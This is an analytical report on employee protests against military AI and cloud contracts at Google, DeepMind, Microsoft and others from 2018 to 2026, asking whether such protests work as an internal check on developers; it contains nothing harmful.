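# Employee protests against military AI contracts as an internal check on developers

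## Military AI contracts and the means staff have to oppose them

Technology workers have protested against their employers' sale of AI and cloud computing to armed forces. These protests drew wide attention in 2018, when thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Staff at Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, have since run their own campaigns, most of which have achieved less.

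The five largest contracts that military and intelligence agencies gave to major technology companies between 2019 and 2022 totaled more than $62 billion, according to a count by the anthropologist Roberto González in In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. Employees who object to such contracts are a small fraction of the workforce, though according to the same article, the technology sector has more internal protest than any other part of the American war industry.

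The protests matter beyond labour relations because they might work as an internal check, meaning pressure from inside a company that can stop, change or delay a decision by its management. A developer needs its employees, and because military customers keep much of their work secret, those employees may hear of a contract before any legislator or journalist does.

### What companies sell and what staff can see

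"Military AI contract" covers at least three different products. The differences matter here because people can object only to what they know about.

In a purpose-built project, the armed forces pay for work on a stated military task. Maven is the standard example. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a Pentagon project to analyze drone surveillance video as part of targeting workflows. Engineers assigned to such a project have a fair idea of what they are making, but their colleagues may not know that it exists. Many Google employees learned of Maven from press reports in March 2018. Its general purpose was then clear enough for them to argue about whether Google should do this kind of work at all.

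A cloud contract may be public knowledge while the customer's use of the service stays obscure, because the company rents out storage, processing and software that the customer operates through its own accounts. Under Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon supply such services to the Israeli government. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the users include Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. An engineer who makes a storage service faster does so for hospitals and armies alike, and can't tell from the work which of them is using it. Hossam Nasr, who worked on Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, told In These Times that he had been unaware of its use by the Israeli military. Sales and billing staff usually know more than engineers, since they see who the customer is and how much it buys, but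 this doesn't tell them what the customer computes.

The newest arrangement places a general AI model on a classified network, a closed government computer system where the developer generally cannot see how its model is used. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements of this kind with Google and six other AI companies in spring 2026. Google's terms allow the use of Gemini for "any lawful purpose", so staff have no particular task to examine. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan said that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed.

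Someone who leaked documents about Maven could show what the software was for. Google's employees have little or no record of how Gemini is used on a classified network, so a leak about it would mainly reveal the wording of the agreement. That is probably one reason so much of the argument in 2026 has been about clauses, such as whether Google may veto a use or must adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

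Military use of general models also changes what it means to refuse. An engineer could ask not to work on Maven. Engineers who install and adapt a general model for a government network could also decline that job, but the model's abilities come from everyone who helped train it. The DeepMind researcher made this kind of complaint, saying that improvements made for other purposes might now be used to harm people without enough oversight.

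In practice the categories overlap. Nimbus is a cloud contract that includes AI tools, and a cloud company can host another developer's model.

### Exit and voice

Dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, or they can stay and try to change what is wrong. These options are usually called exit and voice, terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which considered customers and citizens as well as employees. The labour economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff later used the distinction to explain what unions do besides raise wages, and *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied it to AI researchers.

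The threat of exit strengthens voice, because management takes a complaint more seriously when it believes the person complaining might leave. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its best critics. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, keeps such people in place long enough to argue. DeepMind's staff seem to have had a good deal of loyalty, as the anonymous researcher spoke of a long-standing pride in "doing AI for good".

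Since 2018, staff have mostly opposed military AI contracts by voicing objections. The mildest form is a petition to management, such as the Maven letter, in which employees asked Google to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy against ever building "warfare technology". Staff can also make such demands in a public letter, where customers, journalists and possible recruits will see them. A leak needs only one person and can give others the facts they need to act. News of Google's Gemini deal leaked before the company signed it, and nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing it.

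Sit-ins are hard to ignore, but they give the employer grounds to discipline the protesters. Google dismissed staff after sit-ins over Nimbus in 2024. Less disruptive gatherings also carry some risk. Microsoft dismissed Nasr the day after he organised a vigil on its campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza.

Refusing to work falls between voice and exit, because the employee withdraws labour but keeps the job. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, did this alone. Biddle reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal was announced in April 2026, by combining sick leave with holiday, and resigned in October with a letter urging colleagues to "stay human". Such a resignation is both exit and voice, whereas management may never learn why an employee left quietly. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, also combined the two by resigning after two months of trying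 to prevent the deal from inside the company, as Turner recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

Staff can seek a permanent say in company decisions through a union. In May 2026 DeepMind staff asked Google to recognise two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as the representatives of around 1,000 people tied to the London office, according to Fortune (2026). An employer that recognises a union accepts, by choice or under legal compulsion, that the union bargains for a defined group of staff. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. If such talks fail, British unions can turn to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can impose recognition, according to Reuters. How much influence recognition would give staff over military work is unsettled. *DeepMind Employees Have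 Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites employees who say management's position is that the union could negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over contracts or technologies.

Employment contracts also limit what staff can say. Belfield notes that non-disclosure agreements, which are widespread in the industry, can keep people quiet even after they leave. DeepMind's contract for researchers goes further and bans them for life from sharing negative opinions of the company, though Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is looking to amend the clause after Liguori made it public.

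### How a protest becomes a check

One way to think about all this is to treat employees as a veto player, a term from political science for anyone whose agreement is necessary before the status quo can change. Belfield suggested that the American debate over military AI had three such players: government, company management and staff. As a description of 2018 that is tolerable. But no rule at Google gave employees a vote on contracts, and in 2026 management signed over their objections. Whatever veto they have, they must build each time, and that takes five steps:

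1. Staff learn of the contract.
2. Enough of them object.
3. Their objection threatens the company with a cost.
4. Management changes its decision.
5. The change lasts.

A break at any point is enough to stop the process. Secrecy breaks it at the start, for the reasons given above.

It is hard to say how many employees must object to influence management. About 3,000 Google employees signed the Maven letter in April 2018. The 2026 letter had around a thousand signatures by early May, though the company's workforce had more than doubled in between. Some staff had not heard of it. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes it harder for objectors to find one another. Who objects also matters, since fifty irreplaceable researchers may worry management more than several thousand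 employees it could do without.

Belfield, drawing on labour economics, defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree, and to avoid or absorb one's own. Employees can threaten a developer with departures, trouble in hiring, bad publicity and delay, and the developer can threaten them with dismissal. The government can now also penalise a developer for refusing its terms. When the AI company Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, which let a government use a model for every purpose the law permits, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products. Managers who fear the same treatment have a reason to sign that Google's managers did not have in 2018, so staff must threaten greater losses to outweigh it.

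A protest changed a decision only if management would have acted differently without it, and timing alone cannot show that. In October 2018, four months after the Maven announcement, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. Staff pressure is a plausible cause, but Google said at the time that it lacked some of the government certifications the work required, so it might have withdrawn anyway. A change can also be partial. After protests by staff and customers, OpenAI said in 2026 that it would renegotiate parts of its Pentagon agreement, which counts as a changed decision only if the new terms are binding.

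The Maven protest led Google to publish its AI Principles, which listed weapons and certain kinds of surveillance among the uses it would not pursue. The company removed that pledge in February 2025, so a protest that would have looked like a complete success in 2019 did not secure a lasting commitment.

### Contracts and judgments of risk

A protest can complete all five steps without changing the company's view of the danger. Management may drop a contract because of bad publicity while its risk assessors still consider the use acceptable. Conversely, the assessors may come to consider a use more dangerous, and management may sign the contract anyway.

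Whether protests act as a check on contracts and whether they act as a check on risk judgments are questions that need different evidence. For contracts, the evidence is a deal that the company cancelled, let lapse, delayed or rewrote, along with some reason to think that staff pressure was the cause. For risk judgments, useful evidence would include the results, before and after a protest, of the company's ethics reviews, which examine whether a proposed contract fits its own rules. It would also include whether the developer began to test its models for military tasks or gave somebody the authority to say no. Much less evidence is available on risk judgments because most of it is in internal documents.

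The objections differ in the same way. Liguori did not want to work for a company that was going to help kill people, and no test result would answer that objection. The anonymous DeepMind researcher made the more technical complaint to Nolan that Google was offering a general-purpose model it had not specifically trained or evaluated for such purposes. The researcher thought current models were too slow and too large to run on a drone, and worried more about the precedent that permissive contracts set for later, more capable systems. A developer could address at least part of the researcher's complaint by changing how it evaluates models and what it promises, without giving up military customers.

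The demands of the union campaign at DeepMind include a right of moral refusal for individual employees and an independent ethics oversight body, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. A right of refusal would protect an engineer's conscience, but it would limit a contract only if enough people used it or if those who did were hard to replace. An oversight body could influence how the company judges risk, depending on what it is allowed to see and whether management must listen to it.

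### Main episodes, 2018 to November 2026

| Date | Company | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Google | Press reports reveal the company's work on Project Maven |
| April 2018 | Google | About 3,000 employees sign a letter against Maven |
| June 2018 | Google | The company says it will not renew the Maven contract and publishes its AI Principles |
| October 2018 | Google | The company drops out of the bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract |
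| October 2021 | Google, Amazon | Employees publish a letter against Project Nimbus |
| April 2024 | Google | Employees hold sit-ins against Nimbus, and the company dismisses participants |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Nearly 200 employees sign a letter against military contracts |
| October 2024 | Microsoft | The company dismisses Hossam Nasr after a campus vigil |
| February 2025 | Google | The company removes its pledge on weapons and surveillance from the AI Principles |
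| August 2025 | Microsoft | Protesters occupy the office of the company's president |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | The company cuts off some services to an Israeli military unit |
| February 2026 | Google, OpenAI | Employees of both companies sign a joint letter on the Pentagon's terms |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | Employees object to the company's Pentagon agreement, and at least one senior employee resigns |
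| April 2026 | Google | Close to 600 employees sign a letter against a classified Pentagon deal, which the company signs |
| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind | London staff request recognition of the CWU and Unite |
| 19 May 2026 | Google DeepMind | Management rejects voluntary recognition and agrees to conciliation talks |
| October 2026 | Google DeepMind | Sofia Liguori resigns in protest at military contracts |
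| November 2026 | Google DeepMind | The union campaign moves to a formal application for recognition |

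## Project Maven: how a petition ended one contract

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's software was meant to recognise up to 38 categories of object. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of Maven, described how Google came to take the work in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted Google to build the software. He tried DeepMind first and got no reply, then tried Google Brain, another of the company's AI research groups, without success. Google Cloud, which rents out computing, was looking for customers and agreed to do it.

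### From the contract to the announcement

Google joined the project in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, which kept Google's name out of sight. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) gives the terms as Google staff described them that month. Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, put the deal at $25–30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. Neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Black expected the news to get out eventually and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but Google never announced the contract. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, was more worried. She called the subject "red meat to the media" and urged colleagues to protect the company's image.

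Fifteen million dollars is very little for Google, but the sales team was interested in the work that might follow. Black wrote that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the programme grew. She also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently a reference to JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was already speeding up Google's security certification for cloud services, which Black called "priceless".

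The Intercept read the $250 million as Google's own expected revenue. Black's sentence reads more naturally as the budget for the whole programme, which Google would have shared with other suppliers. If Google had kept the same share as in the first deal, it would have earned roughly $125–150 million a year, though the published emails contain no promise of that.

Google employees began discussing the project in late February 2018, after someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron reported the story about a week later in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them that it was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data, and that the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

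That description was incomplete. Google's engineers were also working directly with the military to improve the product. A team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use it, and an internal timeline shows Google considering how to handle "more challenging use-cases". In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how Cukor hoped to go well beyond sorting video. He wanted a kind of Google Earth for war, on which an operator could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it.

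In their letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, employees demanded that the company cancel Maven immediately and adopt a ban on warfare technology that would also bind its contractors. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google delivered it. In the text that IT-Online reproduced, they also warned of irreparable damage to Google's brand and its "ability to compete for talent", and added that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make the work any less risky for Google.

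The petition had about 3,000 signatures in April, nearly 4,000 by mid-May, and more than 4,000 by the start of June.

Management responded to the protest by defending the project and promising rules. Greene spoke in favor of the project at a staff meeting and later hosted debates with speakers on both sides. At another meeting she described the contract as worth "only" $9 million, well below the figure in her own sales team's email. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) reported in mid-April that the rules were being drafted, but a month later employees were still waiting to see them.

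By then about a dozen people were resigning. Some told Gizmodo that humans, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work. Others complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections. Many explained why they were leaving in a document shared inside the company. One had decided they could no longer recommend working at Google, then wondered why they were still there. Gizmodo knew of no earlier mass resignation at Google over a business decision, and reported that the pressure seemed to have done little to change management's position.

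Academics backed the employees' demands in an open letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They also asked Google to keep its users' personal data out of military operations and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* counted more than 90 signatories on the day of its release. By late June the letter had 1,179, including Yoshua Bengio, who directed Montreal's main machine-learning institute, and the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd. Professors like these train the people Google wants to hire, so their support gave the warning about talent some weight.

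On Friday 1 June, at the cloud division's weekly meeting, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

### What Google did not concede

The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it kept working on Maven for another nine months, while the military's use of the system grew substantially. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that over 60 sites used Maven in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Google's algorithms supported the work in Afghanistan until the contract ended. The protest stopped Google's engineers from improving the software any further, but the Maven team kept using it afterwards, with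 another company maintaining it.

Google made no commitment to forgo other military AI contracts, people who knew of the June decision told The Intercept. The AI Principles, which Pichai published six days after Greene's announcement, ruled out weapons but allowed other work with armed forces. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that the company was still exploring military projects in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care.

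Walker's email, which The Intercept (2019) obtained, also said that the company taking over Maven would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, without its AI services, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved this. The distinction is defensible, since renting out a server contributes less than designing an algorithm to find people in drone footage. But the signatories had written that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties, and many of them would surely have seen this arrangement as doing that.

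### Did the protest cause the decision?

The best evidence that the petition ended the contract is what Greene reportedly told her staff. *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (Boing Boing, 2018) quotes Gizmodo's account of the meeting, in which Greene blamed a backlash that had been "terrible for the company" and said that Google would no longer take on such a project. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, New York Times, 2018) describes the company as hoping to head off a rebellion.

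This is good evidence, but weaker than the number of articles repeating it might suggest. Gizmodo got the remark from three people at the meeting, and Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) seems to rely on the same three. Google did not confirm it. An executive speaking to unhappy employees also has a reason to tell them they were heard. And "backlash" could mean criticism from newspapers and professors as well as from staff.

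At the same meeting, Greene gave another explanation, saying that Google had always described Maven as an 18-month contract. If the company had already meant to leave in March 2019, the protest only led it to announce its departure. That seems unlikely given the emails. The sales team had spent five months competing for the contract, expected the programme to grow and valued it as a way into something far larger. Google could still have lost a later competition or changed its mind for an unrelated reason, but no published evidence from before the protest suggests that it wanted to leave.

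The contract's small size made Maven easier to give up, but it can't explain why Google changed its position within about two weeks. The contract was just as small when Google pursued it and in mid-May, when management was still defending it. Its size may well explain why 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations were enough to change the company's position. A protest of the same strength might have failed against a contract that was already bringing in $250 million a year.

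A more serious rival explanation is that Google gave way to embarrassing headlines and the employees were incidental. Li was worrying about the media in September 2017, months before any employee objected, so Google's managers feared bad publicity apart from any protest. Greene's announcement also came one day after The Intercept published the leaked emails, which made her $9 million figure look evasive.

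Press coverage looks more like the main way the protest hurt Google than a separate cause of its withdrawal. The revolt was a large part of the news, and employees supplied much of what the reporters wrote. Inside sources described the row on the mailing list, the staff meetings and the resignations, and presumably an insider also leaked the emails. Other companies' experience loosely supports this. Maven had also enlisted Microsoft, and according to Black's emails Amazon was handling some related work, but neither had a staff revolt on this scale and neither pulled out.

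The evidence on recruitment likewise concerns a threatened loss rather than a measured one. The signatories predicted trouble in hiring, a departing employee said they could no longer recommend the company, and Wakabayashi and Shane reported that many of Google's top AI researchers feared Maven was a first step towards advanced weapons. There are no published figures on candidates who turned Google down. A dozen resignations would not have hurt a company of that size, but in May 2018 management could not rule out more, including from people it badly needed.

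Google would probably have sought a follow-on contract if its staff had not protested. It is less clear that the protests changed the company's view of the danger. Greene reportedly talked about harm to the company, and accounts of the meeting do not include her saying that Maven was riskier than Google had thought. Even Li's early warning, the most cautious in the published emails, was about how the contract would look.

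### The HoloLens letter at Microsoft

In February 2019 employees at Microsoft tried the same tactic. Three months earlier the company had won a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with up to 100,000 headsets, a version of its HoloLens, which lays digital images over what the wearer sees. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft defends Pentagon HoloLens contract after employee pushback* (2019) quotes the military's stated aim, which was to "increase lethality" by helping soldiers detect and engage an enemy first.

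The employees used that phrase in a letter to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. They wrote that they had not signed up to develop weapons, and they demanded a say in how Microsoft used their work. They argued that the headset would turn war into something like a video game and distance soldiers from the bloodshed. They also judged Microsoft's process for reviewing the ethics of its AI work not "robust enough to prevent weapons development". BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* printed the letter in full.

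The letter began to circulate on a Friday. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns* (2019) first reported more than 50 signatures, and Fin24 (2019) reported more than 100 by the end of that day. A later news report, preserved as a mailing-list copy in Nexa's *Nadella*, put the number at about 250.

Microsoft first responded with a statement, printed by Axios (2019), that it was committed to providing its technology to the Defense Department, including under this contract. On the Monday, Nadella told CNN that Microsoft had made a "principled decision" not to withhold technology from institutions that citizens of democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. He said the question was how to be a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy, not what 100 people wanted. He promised to keep talking with employees, and Microsoft kept the contract.

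If companies responded mainly to how close their product came to killing, Microsoft would have been more likely than Google to give up its contract. Microsoft was equipping soldiers to fight, whereas Google could at least claim that Maven only flagged images for review. Something else must explain why only Google gave up its contract, and there are several possibilities.

One difference is that Google faced about sixteen times as many signatories as Microsoft, although Microsoft was the larger employer. Google also faced them for longer. Its managers refused at first too, and after the first weekend the Maven letter would have looked like a failure. They gave way after three months in which the signatures rose, people resigned and outsiders joined the protest. The HoloLens protest never built up like that, so Nadella's refusal had few consequences for him.

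The contracts were also at different stages. Google's Maven contract had an end date, so the company could let it expire without breaking an agreement, and the Pentagon had months to find a replacement. Microsoft had only just won its contract with the Army and would have had to abandon it. That contract was also worth some thirty times what Google was getting from Maven, although the gap is smaller if one counts the revenue Google hoped for later.

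The two companies had also prepared their staff differently. Google had historically avoided most military work and had concealed this contract, so employees who learned of Maven had reason to feel misled as well as to object to drones. Microsoft's contract had been public since November. In the CNN interview, according to an account reposted by MacSurfer, Nadella said that the company had begun talking with employees in October 2018 about working with the military. Microsoft and Amazon were also the two dominant sellers of cloud services to the government. People who strongly disliked such customers had less reason to be surprised, and some may never have applied for a job at Microsoft.

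Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Most likely, Microsoft's openness helped keep the number of objectors small, which made it easy to refuse them. Nadella had also defended the work on principle, which is awkward to retreat from. Greene had mostly defended Maven by saying how limited it was, and a company that has called a contract minor can drop it without much embarrassment. The value of Microsoft's contract is a problem for this account, because with $479 million at stake the company might have refused even if 4,000 employees had signed.

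### The withdrawal from JEDI

JEDI was a much larger contract that Google at first appears to have given up under pressure from staff, which would help to settle that question. Greene's division was still pursuing it when she announced the end of Maven, but Google dropped out of the bidding in October 2018.

The company gave two reasons. It could not be sure the work would fit its new AI Principles, and parts of the contract required government certifications it did not hold. It added that it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had divided JEDI among several suppliers instead of choosing one.

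Google did trail its rivals in certification. In March, Conger and Cameron had noted that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud products designed to hold information classified as secret, while Google had nothing similar. This was a severe handicap in a contest that only one company could win. In October, Google therefore gave up only a chance, perhaps a small one, of winning $10 billion.

If the AI Principles were the deciding reason, employees deserve part of the credit, because the company wrote those rules in response to their protests. Nolan, the Fortune reporter, writes that the Maven backlash made Google wary of any project to help the American defence industry, which is consistent with its withdrawal four months later. But Google's stated willingness to bid for part of JEDI suggests it objected to certain possible uses, not to the Pentagon as a customer.

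The two reasons may also be connected. Black's emails show that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's certification just as the company joined Maven. Google could have lost some of that help by dropping Maven. If so, the protesters unintentionally weakened its bid for JEDI. This is speculation, as no public document shows that the Pentagon slowed the certification.

A company that expects to lose a bid has a motive to cite its principles when it withdraws, especially when many of its employees have just demanded that it adopt some. Without knowing Google's internal deliberations, we can't conclude from JEDI that staff were able to stop a contract as large as Microsoft's.

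## Written limits on weapons work: how they were won and removed

Google gave up one contract when it dropped Maven. In the AI Principles, which Pichai published the following week, it also made promises about future contracts. A written rule like this can save staff from having to discover the next Maven themselves, collect thousands of signatures again and hope that reporters are still interested. A single reviewer can object by citing the rule, and management has to explain why it doesn't apply.

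A written limit works only as long as it covers the work in question and management leaves it in place. Google's rule covered less than many employees thought, and in February 2025 the company deleted the lines that mattered most to them. DeepMind's older and apparently stricter promise also failed.

### The condition of DeepMind's sale

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis's account of the acquisition agreement: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". TIME instead describes the promise as covering military and surveillance uses. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) told Hassabis that DeepMind had signed a contract with such a condition, and Hassabis did not dispute it.

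The condition very probably existed, though the agreement does not seem to be public. The wording matters because analysing drone footage is intelligence work, whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. Hassabis's version would have barred DeepMind from working on Maven at all. That may be why DeepMind did not reply when Cukor, the colonel in charge of Maven, approached it.

The founders won this condition without a protest, because Google wanted to buy their laboratory and they could refuse to sell. After the sale they had much less to bargain with. They had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the use of their technology, but TIME reports that the board met once and that Google's own AI Principles soon replaced it. In 2021 they tried and failed to get more autonomy from Google, and in 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain. Perrigo adds that Hassabis's life's goal,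 an AI with the full range of human abilities, requires computing power that only a few companies own, which gives Google leverage over him.

The merger also made it less clear which technology the promise covered. In 2014 it was easy to tell which technology came from DeepMind, but Gemini comes from a combined group that includes Google's former in-house researchers. By 2024 Google Cloud was selling DeepMind's technology as part of its own software to customers that included Israel's Ministry of Defense. No public account seems to say when the condition was formally cancelled, if it ever was. It may have lapsed because the people best placed to complain of a breach were those who had sold DeepMind to Google, and one of them, Hassabis, was now a Google executive.

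### What Google ruled out in 2018

Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions. After seven general objectives, it listed four kinds of AI that it would not "design or deploy". It excluded weapons and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. It also excluded technologies likely to cause overall harm, but said it could proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

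The phrase "principal purpose" tied Google's ban to what a product is mainly for rather than who buys it. The ban covered missile guidance and allowed an army payroll system, but much of what armed forces buy from technology companies falls somewhere between. Maven is a hard case. Google could say that the software's principal purpose was to sort video. A critic could answer that finding a person in drone footage directly facilitates an injury if an officer then orders a strike. Both readings are reasonable, so the rule Google adopted in response to the Maven protest did not clearly forbid Maven.

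The words "or implementation" are potentially stricter because they could cover a product that Google built for general use and a customer then made part of a weapon. But Google can apply them only if it knows what the customer is doing, and with cloud services it often doesn't. The surveillance exclusion is weak because governments disagree about which kinds of spying are acceptable, and Google didn't say who would decide.

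Google also said openly that it would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and that it would "actively look for more ways" to help them. It promised to consider, among other factors, whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one, which presumably made cloud services easier to approve than projects like Maven.

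Kelleher (2018) makes the obvious criticism in the headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The criticism is fair, though the employees had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", which is no easier to define. Any short rule on this subject would have needed interpreting, and the problem was that Google alone would interpret it.

### The pledge on autonomous weapons

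Six weeks later, some of Google's most senior AI researchers made a separate promise. On 18 July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Signatories promised to take no part in developing, making, trading or using such weapons, and not to support others who did. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals. DeepMind signed as an organisation. Quartz lists its three co-founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, among the individual signatories, along with Jeff Dean of Google.

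The pledge was much narrower than the AI Principles. Conn defines the weapons it covered as ones that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This definition leaves out drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons, so someone could have signed the pledge and kept working on Maven. But the pledge was absolute about the weapons it did cover, with no exception for cases where the benefits seemed large enough.

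Google could not amend this promise, because it belonged to the people and organisations that had signed it. The only way to enforce it was to embarrass them. Turner tried to do that in 2026, after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose. In Turner's view, signatories still at the company had three honest options: explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say why they no longer stood by it, or quit.

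Whether the deal breaks the pledge depends on what counts as support, and the pledge is too loosely worded to settle that. A signatory could point out that, according to Nolan, the agreement states that Google's technology "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, and a signatory who can't see how the military uses Gemini can't know whether the military is following it. Still, Turner's mildest demand, that signatories explain themselves, is hard to dispute.

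### The DeepMind letter of May 2024

On 16 May 2024, DeepMind staff used the AI Principles to challenge their employer's military sales in a letter to the laboratory's leaders. Nearly 200 people, about 5% of the laboratory, signed it. TIME obtained a copy and reported on it that August.

The signatories wrote that they were "concerned by recent reports of Google's contracts with military organizations". They named no particular military and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", but they linked to reports about Israel. One was a TIME report from the previous month that Google had a direct contract to supply Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services under Project Nimbus. Others alleged that the Israeli military used AI for mass surveillance and to choose bombing targets in Gaza, and that the government required Israeli weapons firms to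 buy cloud services from Google and Amazon. The signatories probably left Israel out of the text so that people could sign without taking a public position on the war.

The letter argued that any involvement with armed forces and weapons manufacturing damaged DeepMind's position as a leader in responsible AI and went against its mission statement and the AI Principles. The principles supported this argument less than the letter implied. In them, Google had said it would keep working with the military, and TIME noted that they did not rule out selling AI to military clients. A targeting system built on Google's AI might well have violated the principles, but an army's ordinary use of cloud storage would not have. In effect, the signatories wanted Google to restore the 2014 condition, which went further than the principles ever had.

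They asked DeepMind's leaders to do three things:

- investigate the allegations that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud;
- end military users' access to DeepMind technology;
- set up a new governance body responsible for keeping that technology from military clients in future.

The last demand was the most ambitious. If Google had only dropped one customer, it could still have signed another, but a body with real authority could have refused the next contract without a new petition.

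Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service and acceptable use policy. She added that she was proud of Google's record on safe and responsible AI, which was why she had joined the company and stayed.

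Ibrahim's first assurance was about what DeepMind built and didn't answer the staff's question about Google Cloud's sales. Her second addressed Cloud's customers, and the policy she cited forbids using Google's products for violence that can cause death or serious harm. But several Google workers had told TIME in April that, for privacy reasons, the company may be unable to tell whether a government customer is breaking the policy.

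Google told TIME only that Nimbus was for Israeli ministries' work on its commercial cloud, and was not aimed at sensitive or classified work, or at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The signatories had already objected in their letter that this did not deny the allegations of violence and unlawful surveillance. One of them called the wording "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

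Three months after the letter, Google had met none of its demands, according to four people familiar with the matter. The small number of signatories may be part of the reason. TIME considered 5% significant in a field where employers compete hard for researchers, but it is not clear that management feared losing these 200, and the letter as TIME describes it contained no threat to leave. The managers they addressed may also have lacked the power to agree. As one DeepMind employee said of military contracts that April, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more."

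### The deletion of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue from its AI principles. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) established this from screenshots of the earlier page. When they asked Google about it, a spokesperson sent them a blog post from the same day.

Hassabis had written that post, Google's *Responsible AI*, with James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They began with the company's annual report on responsible AI, then described changes to Google's rules for testing its most powerful models for dangerous abilities, and then turned to the AI Principles. They didn't mention weapons or surveillance, and a reader who didn't know the old version would not have learned that Google had removed anything.

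They gave several reasons for an update. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology almost as widespread as mobile phones. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks that companies could use. A global competition for leadership in AI was now under way, and they argued that democracies should win it. Companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

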